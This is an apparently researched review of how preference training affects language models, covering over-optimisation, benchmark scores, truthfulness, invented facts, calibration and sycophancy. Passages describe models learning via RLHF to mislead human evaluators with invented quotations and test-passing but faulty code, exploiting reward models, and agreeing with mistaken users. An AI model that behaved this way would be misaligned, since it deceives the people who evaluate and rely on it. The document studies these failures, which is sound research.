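Over-optimisation is when further training against a reward first improves what researchers care about and then makes it worse. The earlier experiment with a "gold" reward model showed this pattern with simulated raters, and Stiennon and colleagues found it with real ones. They trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, raters liked the summaries less and less while their predicted quality stayed high, and eventually the reward model tended to give high scores to the summaries people liked least.

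Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes another way to detect the problem. Researchers split a set of preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and tuned a language model against only one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that reward model's scores no longer carried over to the other's. Using a larger language model, combining several reward models or strengthening the KL penalty can delay the decline, but Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable with a learned reward.

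In these cases, people or a second reward model can still detect the failure. It would be much harder to detect if the model learned to exploit the raters' weaknesses, because their approval would keep rising.

### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this by measuring approval and correctness separately. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Reading a passage of that length at a normal speed would take about 15 minutes.

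The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task and ten students with Python experience for the programming task. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

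They trained the reading model, based on Llama-2-7B, against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because their evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests.

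| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it shows how much more convincing the wrong answers became. After training, the reading model invented more plausible quotations and statistics to support its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed 27% of all the tests, compared with 58% for the earlier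 model's program, but the evaluator caught only the earlier model's mistake.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for actually being correct, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators far less. They concluded that the reward had caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with the setup. They found that the training code for the reading task cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. When they reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The model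 had no way to learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance (50%), so most of the gain depended on access to the passage.

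The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say developers with limited computing power often truncate text. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model deliberately, to represent people who don't have time to check a long document. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice and never mentioned these choices.

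The objection seems fair, since a reward model without access to the passage is less reliable than a hurried person who can read it. But the critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether their more accurate model would also make its remaining errors more convincing. For programming, they found that the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the model to measure the effect. They also accept that optimising for approval can give a model an incentive to mislead.

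Their corrected run is some of the better evidence that preference training can improve accuracy. Training against a reward model built from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes raised the share of correct answers by 23 points. However, the starting score of 49% was no better than guessing between two options, which Chandna and colleagues blame mainly on their limited supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 could probably have answered more of these questions from the start with a better prompt, in which case some of the 23 points came from eliciting ability it already had.

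## Exam and benchmark scores before and after tuning

A persuasive style doesn't raise a model's score on a test with fixed answers, but the score should rise if preference training makes the model less error-prone in general. In early results, tuning lowered several of InstructGPT's scores, raised those of Anthropic's larger models and left GPT-4's average almost unchanged. Some developers of open models have since published scores from just before and just after the preference stage, which makes it easier to tell what that stage contributes.

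### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and three tuned versions of it on public benchmarks. The first version was tuned only on contractors' demonstrations. The second was also trained with reinforcement learning, and the third also had reinforcement learning, combined with further training on pretraining text. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples. For SQuAD and DROP, the F1 score measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. BLEU, the translation score, similarly compares a translation with a reference translation. In HellaSwag the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, and in RTE it judges whether one statement follows from another.

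| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

After plain reinforcement learning, the model scored about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 13 points below it on translation. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 4 and 5 points below GPT-3, so most of the drop seems to have come from reinforcement learning. This attribution is approximate because the reinforcement learning started from a slightly different supervised model.

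Mixing in pretraining text recovered the whole loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. But when the prompt had no worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the mixture raised it only to 15.2.

Some of the loss may come from wordy answers. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replied "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" would be right, but its F1 score would be about 40 out of 100 because only 3 of its 12 words match the reference. Worked examples show the model that a short answer is enough, and they roughly halved the loss on DROP. On SQuAD and translation, the losses were nearly as large with examples as without, so wordiness is probably not the main cause there.

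Ouyang and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses in their smallest model with a stronger KL penalty. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not fully restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward the model earned. This is probably because the penalty compares the model with its starting version only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which were customers' requests, so it doesn't directly stop the model from changing how it reads a passage or translates a sentence. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of tasks than those prompts.

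Mixing extra pretraining text into reinforcement learning makes the gains harder to interpret. On HellaSwag, the model scored below GPT-3 after training on demonstrations and after plain reinforcement learning, and rose above it only with the extra text, which probably caused that gain. RTE is better evidence for tuning because the score rose at every stage, but the test has only 277 questions and most of the rise came from the demonstrations.

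### Losses in small models and gains in large ones

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a more favourable result at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tuned models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on crowdworkers' choices between two replies in a conversation. Before reinforcement learning, they trained each model to respond as though a set of example conversations preceded the user's text, but they did not fine-tune it on human demonstrations. The change from base model to tuned model therefore reflects the effect of human feedback more closely than it does for InstructGPT.

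"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" plots scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, story completion and trivia, but doesn't list them. When the prompt included no worked examples, tuning lowered the average score for small models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the large tuned models did about as well as their base models. These results would fit with tuning having mostly taught the large models to handle questions without examples.

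TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only test on which tuning did not help the large models. This fits the argument that comparisons carry too little information to teach many facts.

Bai and colleagues offer two reasons why tuning might lower small models' scores. Larger models forget less of what they know during tuning. The feedback also came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so its content suited models of that size. The test format may also have contributed, because they listed the answer options in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

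Bai and colleagues tested whether feedback on ordinary conversation carries over to programming. They tuned models that had already had extra training on Python code, using the same conversational preferences, which contained almost no code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, tuning hurt small models and helped large ones. For the 52-billion-parameter models, they tried ten combinations of sampling settings and kept the best for each model, so a poor choice of temperature for the base model can't explain the gain. But the gain was modest, and the base model with a couple of examples of code in its prompt did slightly better than the tuned one.

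The tuned assistant still made elementary mistakes. When the researchers asked whether five is greater than seven, it said yes. When they pointed out that seven is five plus two, it defended its answer by distinguishing addition from the "relative magnitude" of numbers "in isolation".

### GPT-4 on 28 exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of exam scores before and after RLHF. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the base model and the tuned model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. The base model had a lot of help from the prompts, which contained solved questions with explanations, and it wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter.

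Scores on individual exams changed more than the averages did. The tuned model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, and the average change, up or down, was 5.5 points. The table shows 12 of the exams. OpenAI doesn't state most of the question counts, but one can infer them from the percentages and the usual length of each exam. For instance, GRE Quantitative scores of 57.5% and 67.5% fit 23 and 27 correct answers out of 40.

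| Exam | Base model | After RLHF | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | 8 more of 60 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 20.0% | 32.0% | 3 more of 25 |
| USNCO (chemistry olympiad) | 51.7% | 63.3% | 7 more of 60 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | 4 more of 40 |
| AP Physics 2 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 4 more of 45 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% | 5 more of 100 |
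| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | 3 fewer of 58 |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% | 5 fewer of 80 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3% | 76.7% | 4 fewer of 60 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | 3 fewer of 44 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | 4 fewer of 45 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | 8 fewer of 60 |

Scores on the other 16 exams changed by no more than 5.5 points. Several changed by a single question, including those on AMC 10, GRE Verbal, AP Biology, AP Statistics and the SAT reading section.

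Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. With 40 questions, each GRE Quantitative score has a standard error of nearly 8 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 11 points, which is more than the 10-point rise. The fall in AP Microeconomics is the most striking result, at about two standard errors, but we would expect one or two changes of that size by chance among 28 exams. There is no clear pattern by subject either. Scores rose on both chemistry exams and fell on both economics exams. In mathematics, they rose on GRE Quantitative and AMC 12 but fell on SAT Math, AP Calculus and AMC 10.

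The average is more informative than any single row. If we treat the 28 changes as a sample, the mean change is 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.3 to +2.9. RLHF may have slightly helped or harmed GPT-4 on questions like these, but a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. The high exam scores disputed earlier as evidence against the idea that models merely match the average of their text came from the tuned model. But the base model did just as well on the multiple-choice parts, so that ability did not come from human feedback. OpenAI had mixed some training problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, into pretraining, though, so the base model had already been trained in some of the relevant skills.

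OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because it had posed them as plain instructions, which a tuned model follows more readily than a base model, and it considered a fair comparison difficult. The explanation is reasonable, but the omission removes the part of the exams where penalising errors might matter most. A multiple-choice answer gets full marks for the right letter even if the explanation is muddled, while an essay or worked solution has to stay on the subject, avoid contradicting itself and come to an end. Free-response answers are also much closer to what people ask of a chatbot.

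Essays left plenty of room for a difference between the base and tuned models. The tuned GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE but only around the 54th on the writing part, and it got 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams. OpenAI could have tested the base model on longer answers by giving it a few complete ones to imitate, as it did with multiple-choice questions. It had already put one sample essay in the tuned model's prompt. The table is good evidence that RLHF barely changed what GPT-4 knew or how well it reasoned over a short explanation, but without such a test it is very weak evidence about longer answers.

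### Scores after each stage of an open model

OpenAI published no scores between the stages of GPT-4's post-training, so its table can't be used to separate the effect of preferences from that of any demonstrations. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report scores after each stage in *Tülu 3*. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three sizes and applied supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with a version of DPO that adjusts for length, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 60.6 after supervised fine-tuning, 64.7 after preference training and 65.1 after reinforcement learning. The table shows how many points the preference stage alone added or removed.

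| Type of task | Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, judged by a model | AlpacaEval 2 | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 |
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +9.3 | +12.2 | not tested |
| Following exact instructions | IFEval | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | +8.1 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| Harder mathematics | MATH | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 |
| Academic knowledge, with written reasoning | MMLU | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
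| Factual recall | PopQA | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | BigBenchHard | −1.0 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| Reading comprehension | DROP | +1.2 | −3.1 | not tested |
| Programming | HumanEval | −2.3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Programming, stricter checks | HumanEval+ | −2.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Safety | Six tests | −5.9 | −5.4 | −2.2 |
| Average of all tests | | +4.1 | +3.6 | +2.1 |

By far the largest gains are on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that measures how often a language model picks one answer over another, and the test most like the preference training itself. On the nine other tests given to all three model sizes, the average gain was 2.0 points for the 8B model, 1.2 for the 70B model and 0.3 for the 405B model. Gains therefore shrank with size, whereas Bai and colleagues had found that larger models benefited more. One reason may be that the largest model had less room to improve, since it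 already scored 93.6% on GSM8K before the preference stage. These models date from 2024 and are far behind the best of 2026, so the trend may not continue.

The gain in mathematics is harder to dismiss as style, because answers on MATH are either right or wrong. The 8B model's score rose from 31.5% to 42.0%. But when Lambert and colleagues added preference pairs made for mathematics and for programming, neither set improved the scores it was meant to raise. The gain on MATH may therefore come more from general habits, such as showing the working and ending with a clear answer, than from learning mathematics. Verifiable rewards had a more targeted effect. On the 405B model, preference training lowered the MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%, and verifiable rewards then raised it to 67.3%.

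Random variation is unlikely to explain the average gains. Lambert and colleagues repeated the supervised stage with different random seeds, and the averages of five 8B runs were within 0.3 points of each other. The averages of three 70B runs differed by up to 2.6 points, which is close to the 3.6-point gain at that size. But they used the best supervised run as the starting point, so if that run scored high by chance, the gain would look smaller.

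Choices that Lambert and colleagues made during development may have increased the gains. In an early experiment, they tried 11 combinations of preference-training method and settings on a model with an average score of 55.7. Only two improved on that score. The best reached 57.3 and the worst fell to 46.8. They also chose the final mixture of preference data based on its results on the same tests that appear in the table. The table therefore shows what preference training can add after a careful search. A developer who used a standard recipe without such a search might see no gain.

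GPT-4o, rather than humans, supplied the preferences in this pipeline. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues collected four answers from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They paired the answer with the highest average rating, as the preferred answer, with one of the lower-rated answers, as the rejected one. The 8B model trained on about 271,000 such pairs. Using any of four other language models as the judge gave almost the same results.

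Many of the answers came from other models, some more capable than the one being trained, so the 8B model could have improved partly by learning from better answers, as it would from demonstrations. This may be another reason the largest model gained least, since it had fewer better answers to learn from. The results show that preference training can raise scores, but they don't show that the gain comes from human judgement or from marking some answers as worse.

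The Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert and several colleagues work, has kept the same order of stages in its later open models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that verifiable rewards again improved scores at both sizes it compares. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts a preference stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for both its reasoning models and its ordinary chat models.

### Human and synthetic preferences compared

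To find out how much depends on the preferences, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used DPO to train the same supervised model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, on each of 14 sets of preferences. People made the choices in six of the sets, and two more came from votes on web forums. The other six were synthetic, meaning that language models supplied the preferences or the contrast between good and bad answers. Two of the synthetic sets were versions of UltraFeedback.

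The table compares the gain from supervised fine-tuning with the further gain from training on preference data. The columns for human and synthetic data each show an average over six datasets. The last column shows a run on UltraFeedback that used PPO, with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, instead of DPO.

| Ability | Supervised fine-tuning | Human preferences | Synthetic preferences | UltraFeedback with PPO |
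|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | +3.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Reasoning | +10.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +4.2 |
| Programming | +14.4 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| Truthfulness | +23.9 | +2.1 | +6.4 | +14.9 |
| Safety | +59.1 | −9.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Following instructions | not tested | +2.5 | +4.2 | +10.2 |

Ivison and colleagues measured factual knowledge with MMLU and found that all 14 models scored within a point of the supervised model, whichever data they were tuned on. Truthfulness and instruction-following improved most, while supervised fine-tuning had already produced most of the gains in reasoning and programming. Preference tuning might have looked more useful if it had come first, because the gains measured for the first stage include those from learning to answer in the expected format.

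The human data did worse than the synthetic data on average, largely because of two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena. These votes improved reasoning by about 2.5 points and instruction-following by about 6.5, but one set cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and the other cut it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The other four human sets changed safety by at most 1.3 points.

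Most of the sets differed in their prompts and answers as well as in who judged them, so the scores don't show that people are worse judges than models. AlpacaFarm offers the closest to a direct comparison because it includes both human and GPT-4 preferences. The human version led to an average score of 56.2 and the GPT-4 version to 56.9, but the GPT-4 version had twice as many examples. How raters are questioned may matter more. HelpSteer, in which people rated several aspects of each answer separately, did as well with 9,270 examples as another human set, HH-RLHF, did with 158,530 overall choices, possibly because a separate question about correctness leads raters to check for errors that an overall impression would miss.

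The gains in reasoning may again have come partly from writing out the steps. Models trained with PPO did this on mathematics problems far more often than models trained with DPO, even when the prompt contained no example of it. Scores also rose when Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. The PPO model's score on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, but its average over all tests rose by only 0.6 points.

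*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested which errors reward models can recognise. The reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained for the paper was right 91% of the time when the bad answers missed the point of the request, 74% when they contained factual errors, 62% when they contained mistakes in mathematics and 44% when they broke a precise instruction, such as to avoid a certain letter. The best model listed in the paper followed the same order, from 98% down to 66%. Tuning against reward models like these therefore rewards staying on the subject much more reliably than getting the details right.

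Developers can avoid relying on a weak judge by building preference pairs whose labels are bound to be right. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues took prompts with exact constraints and had GPT-4o relax one of the constraints. An answer to the relaxed prompt served as the losing answer to the original, so no judge had to notice the violation. The 8B model was trained on nearly 20,000 of these pairs and gained 8.3 points on IFEval. The 70B model was trained without them and gained 0.5 points, but it had started about nine points higher.

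## Truthfulness, invented facts and confidence

Penalising errors should help most where the training text is often wrong. TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions that such text often answers wrongly. One is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. You can, but a model that continues text in the most likely way may repeat the proverb that you can't.

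### Common falsehoods

One stage of InstructGPT's training roughly doubled its share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* makes it possible to identify that stage because it also lists scores for the version tuned only on demonstrations. The second row of the table covers closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text.

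| | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Closed-domain answers with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

The TruthfulQA score did not improve after training on demonstrations but nearly doubled after preference training. Chance can't explain the rise, since a score of 41% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. InstructGPT's last stage also mixed in pretraining text, but that text is an unlikely cause because it contains the same popular falsehoods. The result fits the theory that a reward can remove a mistake common in the corpus if the judges know it is wrong. Few of the contractors' demonstrations can have dealt with popular myths, but someone comparing two answers has a good chance of recognising a myth as false.

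TruthfulQA has weaknesses that make the gain look larger or more general than it is. Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage against any other model. When Ouyang and colleagues scored only the remaining questions, the improvement shrank by just a couple of percentage points. They call the gain "small but significant" in one part of their paper and a doubling in another. Both descriptions are fair, since InstructGPT still failed to give a truthful and informative answer more than half the time.

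A model can also be truthful by avoiding the question, so the test counts informative answers separately. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at withholding answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT learned to hedge too much because they had told their contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. GPT-3 said that the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT's answer is clearly better, but part of the improvement comes from making fewer definite claims.

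GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. Its base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI reported a large improvement after RLHF. The tuned model no longer chose the saying "you can't teach an old dog new tricks", though it still incorrectly answered a question about an American guitarist named Elvis who was the son of an actor (the correct surname is Perkins). OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, which had been public for more than a year. If the gain is genuine, RLHF probably changed which answers the model preferred, because its average exam score barely changed. Tülu 3's preference stage likewise improved TruthfulQA scores but not factual recall.

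The gain doesn't always appear. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and found no significant change in its average score on three safety tests, including TruthfulQA.

### Invented facts

The InstructGPT paper reports that, on closed-domain tasks, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented content, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. (OpenAI's post gives 17% for InstructGPT.) Either figure is a large improvement, but the version tuned only on demonstrations did better, at 7.8%. Preference training seems to have reversed part of the improvement from training on demonstrations.

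One possible reason is that a good summary written by a contractor stays close to its source, so a model that imitates such summaries learns to do the same. Comparisons reward many other qualities. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Length may also play a part, because a short answer has less room for false additions. On a separate test of offensive language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the demonstration-only model wrote very short or degenerate text. The result doesn't refute Schulman's argument for feedback, which concerns questions a model must answer from memory.

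InstructGPT also tended to answer questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. Raters therefore probably had few chances to penalise this type of error.

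Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a base model would invent facts even if its training text contained no errors. Their proof connects writing an answer to judging one. Suppose a judge sees valid answers half the time and randomly chosen errors the other half, and accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

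$$err_{write} \ge 2\, err_{judge} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid answers and δ measures how far the model's probabilities for the accepted answers, taken together, differ from those in the training data. A model that can't separate valid answers from errors must therefore write errors.

Suppose a model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects them all and is wrong whenever the date is valid, which is half the time. The formula then gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This is close to the actual error rate of a random guess, which is 364/365.

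Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

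A base model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict its training text badly. The result therefore applies to models that predict text well, and post-training could still reduce invented facts by changing the base model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues think post-training often fails to do this because most influential benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can never lower a model's score.

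Suppose two models know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 right. The guesser scores 64% and the cautious model 60%, although the guesser has made 360 false statements. With a penalty of one point for each error, the cautious model would lead by 600 points to 280. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, and stating them in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of three points, as in Goldberg's scheme for training.

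This part of the argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much right-or-wrong grading causes models to invent facts. Tu and colleagues' example of a model that answered more questions without being more accurate is at least consistent with it. Human raters who prefer confident answers and don't check them create an even stronger incentive to guess than the benchmarks do.

### How tuning changes a model's confidence

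A model that knows when it is likely to be wrong could warn its users or decline to answer. On a multiple-choice test, researchers read its confidence from the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D. For answers in the model's own words, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, take the average probability of the tokens in the answer. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. To measure the error, researchers sort N answers into groups B₁ to B_M by confidence and calculate

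$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \left| acc(B_m) - conf(B_m) \right|$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in a group and conf is the average confidence. If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is two thirds of 0.2, or 0.13.

OpenAI compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse.

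The difference between the two training objectives may explain this. Suppose a model narrows a question down to two options, and in cases like this the first is right 70% of the time. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the first option a probability of exactly 70%. If training instead gives one point for a correct answer, the first option earns 0.7 points on average and the second 0.3, so without a KL penalty the best policy is to choose the first every time. With β at 0.5, the penalty limits the first option's probability to about 84%. That option is still right only 70% of the time, so the model has become overconfident without losing any knowledge.

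Other experiments are less clear-cut. Mukobi and colleagues measured the squared gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU, averaged over ten levels of confidence. Applying RLHF directly to LLaMA-7B reduced this error from 0.0212 to 0.0162, which means the typical gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 13. But that run did not significantly increase the reward, so it is weak evidence of what successful RLHF does. When they started from a version of LLaMA that had already been instruction-tuned, RLHF did increase the reward, and the error rose slightly, from 0.0081 to 0.0102.

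Their own method, SuperHF, reduced the error from both starting points. It samples several answers, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest and fine-tunes the language model on that answer with a KL penalty. The error fell to 0.0050 when training started from the instruction-tuned model. Overconfidence may therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the human preferences. Instruction tuning alone had already cut the error by more than half, so tuning doesn't always damage calibration.

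Tan and colleagues measured calibration on TriviaQA after each stage of post-training for Olmo 2 7B, using several methods of estimating confidence. Stated confidence is the figure the model gives when asked, and agreement between samples is how often repeated answers have the same meaning. The table shows the calibration error for each method.

| Source of confidence | After demonstrations | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
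|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

The first row supports the usual view that post-training harms calibration, although the error was already considerable before the preference stage. The other rows are evidence against that view. The model's stated confidence was a better guide to its accuracy after preference training than before. Tan and colleagues attribute the changes in stated confidence largely to how well a model follows instructions. Even so, the second row may matter more to chatbot users, who normally see a model's words and not its token probabilities.

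Calibration error doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is always 90% confident when right and 80% when wrong is badly calibrated, but its confidence would still identify every error. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this separation in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each question and used the variation in meaning as a measure of uncertainty. They calculated the chance that a wrong answer would have higher uncertainty than a right one, which would be 50% if the measure were useless.

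On TriviaQA this chance was 87.5% for the base model and 79.2% for the chat model. On Natural Questions, which collects questions that people typed into Google, it was 77.8% and 68.1%. The chat model was also more sensitive to wording. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six phrasings of each question, its results rose to 83.6% and 73.1%, about halfway to the base model's, which hardly changed. Some of the remaining difference may come from the measure, because Cox and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, and a model whose tuning has already concentrated probability on fewer answers will vary less at the same setting.

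The tuned model apparently keeps much of the base model's information about its own reliability. In the simplest version of BaseCal, the tuned model writes an answer and its base model computes the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031. It worked less well on Natural Questions, where the error fell from 0.453 to 0.246. Tan and colleagues also trained a linear conversion from the tuned model's last internal layer to the base model's, which avoids running the base model for every answer. With this conversion, the TriviaQA error was 0.039. The training used no correct answers, so the conversion can't have learned from them which of the model's answers were wrong.

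An earlier and even simpler method by Luo and colleagues (2025) finds multiple-choice questions on which the base and tuned models agree, then learns one temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities into line with the base model's. When Tan and colleagues tested it on MMLU, it lowered the error of three tuned models from 0.11–0.26 to 0.05–0.07. If one temperature can correct most of the error, tuning must have made the model overconfident in much the same way across questions, as the two-option example suggests.

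These repairs help when a model withholds answers below a chosen level of confidence. Tan and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and at every one they tried, the answers the model gave were more accurate with the corrected confidence than with the original. But the repairs require access to both models' internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't usually provide.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

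Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Human feedback can reward it directly, because people may rate an answer more highly for supporting what they already believe. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) describes several forms: an assistant may adjust its feedback to suit the user, abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", adopt a wrong answer that the user suggests, or repeat the user's mistakes. In the human preference data the paper examined, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

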